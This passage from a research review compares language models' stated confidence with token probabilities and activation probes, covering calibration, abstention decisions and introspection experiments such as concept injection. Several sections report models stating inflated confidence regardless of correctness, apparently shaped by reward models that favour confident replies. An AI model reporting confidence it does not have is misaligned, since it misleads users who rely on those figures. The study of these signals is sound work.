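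The researchers estimated these conditional probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question and measuring how often the answers matched, rather than by using token probabilities. Ten samples give a noisy estimate. If a model would give an answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, so that share will sometimes be 0.9. The answer is no more likely to be right in those cases, which makes the internal measure look worse calibrated than it is.

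The study also reports an "AUC", which measures accuracy on the model's most confident answers as the share of answers kept grows from none to all. Unlike the AUROC, this AUC is higher for a more accurate model even if its confidence distinguishes correct answers from errors no better.

### Evidence for token probabilities

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2.

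Token probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every model, ranging from 0.70 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. (The abstract gives slightly different ranges, and the range for token probability was 0.67 to 0.83 in a preprint with seven models.) The models stated confidence above 80 for most answers, usually in multiples of five, which left little room to distinguish doubtful ones. Token probabilities were also high, but they varied more.

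For each signal, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model and signal | AUROC | Right answers above cut-off | Wrong answers above cut-off | Accuracy above | Accuracy below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stated | 0.70 | 66% | 26% | 95% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, token probability | 0.87 | 79% | 13% | 98% | 66% |
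| Llama 3.1 70B, stated | 0.58 | 90% | 72% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, token probability | 0.84 | 66% | 9.6% | 96% | 59% |

GPT-4o's cut-off for token probability rounds to 100%, so an answer with a probability of 0.98 fell into the doubtful group, although most people would call 0.98 high. The researchers also set the cut-offs using the same answers they tested them on, which probably makes both signals look slightly better than they would on new questions.

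The advantage of internal signals varies. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a small model that answers questions about images stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 test conditions. Its average was 0.87 even on dark images, where it got only 22% of the questions right. Its internal confidence had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99, though each condition had only about 100 questions.

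*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports much weaker internal signals in Gemma 3 27B. A calibrated confidence score had an AUROC of 0.62, and a readout of the activations just before the answer had 0.59. Token probability was also weak on medical questions from mainland China in two of Bentegeac and colleagues' smaller models, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.59. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the better predictor changed with the scoring context. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question but a lower one in the original prompt.

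### Why ranking and calibration can have different winners

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares a model's stated confidence with a probe on its activations. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, predicts the outcomes of news events. On 3,020 forecasts, the two signals were equally good at ranking, but the probe had less than half the calibration error:

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.093 |
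| Probe | 0.756 | 0.044 |

Most of the error in stated confidence was at the top of the scale. The model was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75. Forecasts with higher stated confidence were still correct more often, and AUROC depends only on this ranking.

A developer could therefore correct the stated figures without changing the model, by displaying 0.70 in place of 0.93 and 0.44 in place of 0.75. This would lower the ECE but leave the AUROC the same, because an order-preserving conversion can't improve a poor ranking.

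The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on forecasts already marked right or wrong, while the stated figures were not corrected. A test on competition mathematics was fairer because the researchers also used marked answers to correct the stated figures, which came from a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected figures had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). But the probe was best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities, the best signal that did not use a probe.

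In two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, probes had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence (0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255) and an AUROC about 0.1 higher. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROC advantage could have been due to chance once the researchers removed cases in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

Ranking matters more than calibration to a developer with a set of marked answers, who can use them to correct the calibration. Someone reading a single reply can't make that correction, so they need the confidence score itself to be accurate. Corrections can also fail on new material. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the forecasting probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587.

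### What overall scores reveal about disagreements

AUROC and ECE are computed over all of a model's answers, but a user who sees the two signals disagree about one answer wants to know which to believe. Overall results can partly answer this. Suppose we use each signal to label answers "accept" above its cut-off and "doubt" below it. When the signals agree, their labels are either both right or both wrong, so any difference in their total number of right labels must come from the answers on which they disagree.

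GPT-4o got 89% of the medical questions right. Token probability correctly classified 79% of its right answers and 87% of its wrong ones, or about 80 of every 100 answers. The same calculation for stated confidence gives about 67. When the two signals disagreed, token probability was therefore right more often, by about 13 cases per 100 questions.

Token probability gives more right verdicts than stated confidence in eight of the nine models. The exception is Llama 3.1 70B, for which stated confidence gives about 77 right verdicts per 100 questions and token probability about 71. Accepting every answer would give about 79, because most of the model's answers were right. But this count treats accepting a wrong answer as no worse than doubting a right one. For every 100 questions, using Llama's token probability meant accepting about 2 wrong answers and doubting 27 right ones, compared with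 about 15 and 8 for its stated confidence. Token probability is therefore the better guide for Llama if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as bad as doubting a right one.

### Accuracy within each of the four types

A researcher has to sort the same answers by both signals at once to see how often answers with each combination of signals are right. Kumar and colleagues and the medical study score the signals separately, so neither reports these figures.

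The calculation is simple once the data are available. Suppose a developer marks 1,000 answers and sorts them by type:

| Type | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent alignment | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| Internal overconfidence | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| External overconfidence | 230 | 115 | 50% |
| Consistent discordance | 150 | 45 | 30% |

The two signals disagree on 350 answers. Internal confidence correctly predicts whether the answer is right in 205 of these cases, being high for 90 right answers and low for 115 wrong ones. Stated confidence predicts correctly in the other 145.

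Separate tables for each signal could hide a very different pattern. Here, 550 of the 620 answers with high internal confidence are right, as are 575 of the 730 with high stated confidence. The following answers would produce exactly the same totals:

| Type | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent alignment | 540 | 530 | 98% |
| Internal overconfidence | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| External overconfidence | 190 | 45 | 24% |
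| Consistent discordance | 190 | 115 | 61% |

Internal confidence is again right in 60 more of the disagreements than stated confidence, 165 against 105. But three quarters of the internally overconfident answers are now wrong, whereas three quarters were right in the first table. Low stated confidence is therefore a much more useful warning in the second case, and separate tables can't show this difference.

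The cut-offs also affect these results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* sorted 831 items by two signals, using a cut-off of 0.5. It found 90 items with low stated and high behavioural confidence, and 9 with high stated and low behavioural confidence. But it had first calibrated the stated confidence, which then never rose above 0.5 in eight of the nine test settings. Those settings could not produce any items of the second kind, so the ten-to-one ratio is largely due to the cut-off.

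### A rule for accepting, checking or resampling

The accuracies can be turned into a rule once the developer puts a cost on mistakes. Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 unit and always finds any error, while accepting a wrong answer costs 5. Accepting an answer then has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − accuracy), which is below 1 only if the accuracy is above 80%. In the first table, only consistent alignment passes. The developer can compare this rule with simpler ones:

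| Rule for the 1,000 answers | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,450 |
| Accept if stated confidence is high, check the rest | 1,045 |
| Check everything | 1,000 |
| Accept if internal confidence is high, check the rest | 730 |
| Accept if both are high, check the rest | 700 |

Using stated confidence alone costs more here than checking every answer, because so many of the answers accepted on that basis are wrong. Using it as a second signal alongside internal confidence saves 30 units, because it exposes some errors that have high internal confidence. With the answers in the second table, the same rule would cost 510 units and save 220.

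Resampling takes fewer resources than some checks, but it works only for some answers. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.98, ten new samples will all match it about 82% of the time, so they are weak evidence of whether it is right. Internally overconfident answers therefore need an outside check. When internal confidence is low, a developer could have the model reason through the question ten times and accept an answer that nearly all the attempts reach.

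Suppose resampling costs 0.1 units per question. The attempts agree on 160 of the 380 answers with low internal confidence in the first table, and 150 of those 160 are right. Resampling all 380 then costs 38 units, the ten wrong answers cost 50, and checking the other 220 answers costs 220. The total is 308 units, compared with 380 for checking every answer.

Such a rule needs enough marked answers of each type. An accuracy of 75% on 120 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 83%, which includes the 80% threshold. The developer should also test the rule on answers not used to set it. Zhang and colleagues give similar advice about stated confidence when a model's internal signals are unavailable.

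A second signal can also predict correctness well on its own and still add little to the first. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combines stated confidence with a score computed from a model's reasoning. For Gemini on medical questions, stated confidence alone had an AUC of 0.751, but adding it to the score raised the AUC by only 0.002. For Claude on MMLU-Pro, adding it raised the AUC by 0.112, and Claude's stated confidence hardly changed when the researchers asked for it again. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Claude's stated confidence was much less stable and raised the AUC by only 0.006.

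### Who can see internal confidence

Anyone who runs an open model can read its logits, but developers using a commercial model can see only what the company's programming interface (API) returns. Bentegeac and colleagues obtained log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities, for three of OpenAI's GPT models. They could not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini because their APIs did not return log-probabilities when the study began in 2024.

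Access to token probabilities can vary even within one family of models. Kumar and colleagues couldn't get them from Google's PaLM 2, but Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, obtained the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens from one version of it. A developer therefore has to check the current documentation for the exact model, and whether access covers reasoning models as well as direct answers.

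Repeated sampling works without log-probabilities, as in Tian and colleagues' study, but ten samples need about ten times as much computation as one. Bentegeac and colleagues consider such methods impractical in a clinic. Asking a model once for its confidence takes almost no extra computation, which helps explain why developers use it even though it is worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

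### How people respond to expressed confidence

In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues tested how a chatbot's wording affects trust. The participants were 301 Americans, most of whom knew little about the subjects of the questions. They read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

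When given the models' ordinary explanations, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation with low, medium or high confidence and at three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to that confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The benefit may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of internal confidence. If a model is nearly certain of most answers, matching its wording to its probabilities will change little.

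*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores made people's trust better calibrated but did not improve their decisions. People couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores. If five answers each have a score of 80%, a reader can expect one to be wrong but can't tell which one from the scores.

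The way an interface displays uncertainty also affects how people use the answer. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. A single uncertainty cue for the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Cues attached to relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. A better signal may therefore do harm if readers treat it as a substitute for checking.

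### The cost of trusting the wrong signal

External overconfidence about a wrong answer leads readers to rely on that answer. In a radiology study that Bentegeac and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 rated its confidence at least 8 out of 10 for all of its wrong answers, and GPT-4 did so for 77% of its own.

Internal overconfidence, where a model's token-based confidence exceeds its stated confidence, can lead a reader to discard a right answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes a model that was asked to identify the theme of an image. It correctly chose "playing guitar" with a token-based confidence of 90%, but stated only 59% and gave 41% to "music". A program that rejected answers with a stated confidence below 60% would have rejected this one.

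A developer who relies on a well-calibrated signal also loses correct answers if the signal is only moderately good at ranking them above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts the usual AUROC on realistic factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 right and 25 wrong, the model would keep at most 37 right answers and about 2 wrong ones.

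## Is stated confidence a report on the model's own state?

A model's confidence rating is a report on its own state only if that state causes the rating, so that a change in the state would change the rating. Accuracy is not enough, because a model can state a true figure it learned from its training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for a genuine self-report. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes. The influence must be internal, so that the model is not just reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state before putting this into words. A model's description of itself as "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it is ungrounded if it comes from training.

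Internality is the hardest condition to check for confidence, because most rating prompts show the model its answer, and it could judge that answer as it would judge anyone else's. Philosophers call the alternative privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the difference with hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer. It also describes a model that correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. The model may have been guessing from the text, as any reader could, rather than introspecting, since it generally reported a low temperature when asked to write a "factual" sentence.

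### Is token probability a belief?

A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities would be a failed self-report only if stated confidence were supposed to describe those probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that the probability of a string is, by definition, how likely the model is to generate it. Generating a string is different from believing it. For example, after "Once upon a time, the moon was made of", a model might give "cheese" a high probability without treating the claim as true.

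Token probability is closer to degree of belief in factual question answering, where the training text mostly follows a question with a correct answer. Base models are well calibrated, which supports treating their probabilities on such questions as something like degrees of belief. But token probability also depends on things unrelated to whether an answer is true, such as how the model tends to begin a reply and how bad the other options are.

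A mismatch between stated confidence and token probability doesn't by itself show that a model is dishonest or ignorant of its own state. The model would be dishonest only if it had one estimate of whether its answer is true and stated another, and ignorant of its own state only if it misdescribed the state it was asked about. Both numbers can be right if the prompt asks how likely an answer is to be correct, while the token probability measures how likely the model is to choose a particular answer letter.

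### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence tracks whether the model will stand by its answer, as distinct from whether the answer is correct. The model first answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the answer again and rates how likely it is to be correct. The last prompt shows the question and the answer but not the rating, and introduces a choice for the first time. The model can commit to the answer, in which case a fictitious user sees it, or abstain and reply "I don't know".

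The main experiment used four models without step-by-step reasoning. They answered factual questions from SimpleQA, converted to four options, and science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Kumaran calibrated the token probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature fitted on separate questions. For each signal, the study reports

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

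The AUROC for the decision is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen withheld one. The table gives the gaps for ratings on the worded scale and for calibrated token probabilities.

| Model | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, token | MMLU-Pro, stated | MMLU-Pro, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
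| GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The contrast is clearest for Gemma 4. On SimpleQA, its ratings had an AUROC of about 0.53 for correctness, little better than guessing, but 0.80 for its later decision. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.66 for correctness and 0.62 for the decision. The contrast is weaker for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, whose token probabilities also predicted the decision noticeably better than correctness on SimpleQA.

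The standard prompt included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without that advice, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained. The gaps also appeared in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2. In these models, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of +0.16.

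Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is best understood as a readout of "commit-readiness", though it still carries some information about correctness. The paper is a single-author preprint from Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemma and Gemini models.

### The threshold objection

Stated confidence can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts whether the model is correct, even if it is purely an estimate of correctness. In the same way, a person's confidence that it will rain predicts whether they take an umbrella better than it predicts rain, because they act on their forecast even when it is wrong.

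Suppose a model rates its confidence in two right answers at 0.9 and 0.4 and in two wrong answers at 0.8 and 0.3, and it abstains whenever the rating is below 0.5. The ratings perfectly separate the answers it gives from those it withholds, so the AUROC for predicting the decision is 1. The AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.75, because the right answer has the higher rating in three of the four right-wrong pairs. The two AUROCs differ by 0.25 even though the ratings are only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

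Kumaran recognises this problem and tries to solve it with a residual analysis. A regression predicts each rating from the calibrated token probability, a proxy for the model's evidence that the answer is right. The residual is the rating minus this prediction, or the part of the rating that token probability does not explain. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

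The part of stated confidence that token probability did not explain still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance level (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token probability that stated confidence did not explain predicted both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69). The two residuals therefore differ clearly in how well they predict correctness, but the residual of stated confidence was not reliably better at predicting the decision (p = 0.23).

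This analysis answers the objection only if the noise enters the rating after the model has formed the estimate it acts on, because such noise would not predict the decision. If the estimate itself contains the error, the error affects both the rating and the decision. Suppose two answers each have a token probability of 0.7, but the model estimates their chances of being right at 0.9 and 0.5 and withholds any answer it puts below 0.6. If the regression predicts a rating of 0.7 for both, the residuals are +0.2 and −0.2. These residuals perfectly predict which answer the model withholds, but if the errors are random, they are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. The model has still made a single estimate of correctness and used it for both the rating and the decision.

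The residual analysis therefore shows that the rating and the decision share something that token probability lacks and that does not help predict correctness. That could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken judgement that the answer is right.

Kumaran also gives weight to the finding that the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5 in several cases, meaning that correct answers tended to have lower residuals. The subtraction itself can cause this. When ratings hardly vary, subtracting a prediction that rises with token probability leaves a residual that falls as token probability rises. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro, for example, were almost all 100, and their residual had an AUROC of 0.215. Token probability had an AUROC of about 0.79 here, so reversing its ranking should give about 0.21. Kumaran flags these ratings as degenerate, but less extreme bunching could produce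 a weaker version of the same effect.

### The decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran then looked at Gemma 4's activations just after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found a signal that influences ratings in Gemma 3. Although the prompt did not mention abstaining, a linear probe on these activations predicted the later decision on whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

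The decision probe's outputs fell into two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that Gemma withheld. Gemma therefore seems to encode something close to a yes-or-no verdict on the answer before anyone asks for a decision.

Kumaran's suggestion that the verdict forms only after the model answers is less clearly supported. The decision probe had an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer options appeared, so the rise to 0.94 could come partly from processing the options. A lower score for correctness is also to be expected, because the model produces the decision itself, while correctness depends on facts it may not have learned.

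Kumaran used steering to test whether activations linked to the rating can change the decision. To find a rating direction, Kumaran subtracted Gemma 4's average activations for answers with low ratings from those for answers with high ratings. Kumaran found a token-probability direction in the same way. The two directions partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. Kumaran removed the overlap from the rating direction, then added or subtracted what remained just before Gemma made its choice on 200 test questions.

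Steering towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained anyway. Steering along the part of the token-probability direction that did not overlap with the rating direction also changed whether Gemma abstained. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly (cosine of about 0.80).

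The result is more than a correlation between stated confidence and behaviour. As Kumaran notes, it shows that a direction associated with ratings can influence the decision, but not that the rating itself causes the decision. A model that abstains when it judges its answer to be wrong would produce the same result.

### Evidence from introspection experiments

*Looking Inward* (2024) tested directly whether models have privileged access to their own states. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the output. The models predicted these features better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour. This ability could help with confidence, since a model that can predict its own answer might also be able to tell how settled that answer is. But the advantage required special training and disappeared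 for longer replies. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without such training, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences where only one is grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability, and by how much, then asked the model which was better or whether each was acceptable. A second experiment did the same with two possible next words in a text.

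If a model has privileged access to its own state, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The researchers tested this by comparing models of varying similarity, including copies trained from different random starting points. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. Even within one model, the correlation between replies and probabilities on the grammar task never exceeded 0.25.

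Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.47 between GPT-4's internal and stated confidence. This doesn't establish that the model has access to its own probabilities, because an easy question could raise both kinds of confidence without such access. To rule that out, a researcher would have to show that a model's ratings match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

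The negative result has limits. The prompts asked about English rather than the model's probabilities, so the replies were not self-reports in the ordinary sense. The researchers also acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a more direct test called concept injection. The experimenter records the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Because the experimenter planted the concept, the model's answer can be checked against a known fact about its internal state.

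When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20% of trials. The model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Base models showed no net ability to detect injections, which suggests that later training matters.

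Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to confidence because it tests whether a model stands by its output. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude therefore seems to check its earlier activations when deciding whether an output was its own. Gemma's ratings do not appear to depend on such a check, since the ratings did not change when researchers intervened on the activations just before the answer.

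None of Lindsey's experiments included a confidence rating. They show that some models can give grounded reports of their own states, though unreliably, and that the models may invent details such as how an injection "feels".

Later work disputes what the models detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes replications in open models and a rival explanation called probability matching, in which the injected concept makes the preceding text look unusual and the model detects that instead of its own state. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell an injection from a matched change to the input. If so, the 20% may measure a general ability to detect anomalies.

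Other evidence suggests that models can detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, the logits of open models carried a signal of the injection even when the models' replies denied it, and the signal weakened in the final layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms. A state can therefore affect the computation without appearing in the reply, as the failed-readout account proposes for confidence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

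### A report of an internal evaluation

On one reading, stated confidence reports the model's assessment of its finished answer. Kumaran and colleagues relate this to second-order accounts of human confidence, in which people evaluate a choice using information that partly differs from what led to it. A second-order system can detect an error after making it, which a first-order system cannot do because its confidence only reflects the strength of the original choice.

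The best evidence that stated confidence reports on a model's own state comes from a causal intervention on Gemma. Its confidence rating changed when its activations after the answer were swapped, which satisfies the grounding condition for some state, though not for token probability. The ratings were also informative about correctness, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 on that study's trivia questions. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven cases where both were available.

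Both patterns can arise under this separate-evaluation account even if neither signal is faulty, because an answer's token probability depends on the other options and its rating doesn't have to. If the account is right, removing a near-duplicate of an answer should raise that answer's token probability but leave its rating about the same.

A model doesn't need privileged access to its own state to express confidence in an answer, because it could evaluate that answer with the same general knowledge it would apply to someone else's.

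### A signal of readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran interprets the rating as expressing how willing the model is to commit to an answer. The main evidence is that ratings predict the later decision to answer or abstain much better than they predict correctness, across eight models and with both versions of the abstention prompt. The near-categorical signal in Gemma 4 fits this interpretation well, because a decision, unlike a probability, has only two possible outcomes.

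On this reading, an externally overconfident answer is one the model would give a user despite strong competing options, and an internally overconfident answer is one it would withhold despite clearly preferring it. GPT-4 would then probably have withheld "school" and "discreet shouting" but committed to "teeth". Among answers with the same token probability, the rating should be a better predictor of what the model will do than of whether it is right. The residual analysis found this pattern, but a mistaken evaluation would also produce it.

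### A learned manner of speaking

The rating may instead be mostly a habit of speech learned in training. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A plausible cause is training with reward models that favour confident replies. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can also shift ratings.

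When a model debates an identical copy of itself, the two sides' true chances of winning must average 50%, so their stated confidence can be checked against that figure. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) had ten models debate policy questions over three rounds and privately state their chance of winning after each speech. In debates between identical copies, the stated chances averaged 64% after the first speech and 75% after the last. When the prompt told the models that their chance was exactly 50%, the average started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

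The rise may reflect one-sided evidence as well as a confident style. Each model estimated its chance of winning after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech for that round, so the newest arguments always favoured its own side. This doesn't justify an average estimate above 50%. The estimates are also about winning a debate, not whether an answer is true.

If the model gives ratings out of habit, external overconfidence should appear wherever token probability falls well below the usual rating. With the margin of 0.2, a model that always states 0.9 would be externally overconfident on every answer with an internal confidence below 0.7. It would never be internally overconfident, because its internal confidence could exceed 0.9 by at most 0.1. Internal overconfidence would appear only if something led the model to give a lower rating, such as an instruction to be cautious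 or a question about the user's personal life. The "school" example contains such a cue, but the "discreet shouting" example does not.

Habit can't fully explain every model's ratings. Replacing the answer changed ratings even in models with 3 billion parameters, so those ratings depended on the answer being judged. But a model can evaluate its answer and still, out of habit, express the result on an inflated scale. Habit probably accounts for most of the rating in small models that nearly always choose the top of the scale.

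### Separating evaluation from readiness

Evaluation and readiness are harder to tell apart, because a model that judges an answer to be right will usually be ready to commit to it. One way to separate them is to change the penalty for errors before the model gives its rating, for example by telling it in the prompt that a wrong answer loses ten times as many points as an abstention. The model should then abstain more often, but its rating should fall only if it reports readiness rather than an evaluation.

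Kumaran's two abstention prompts could not test this, because the model gave its ratings before it received either one. They do show that the model's willingness to answer at a given confidence rating can change with the prompt. With the same ratings, GPT-4o withheld about twice as many SimpleQA answers when the prompt called for caution.
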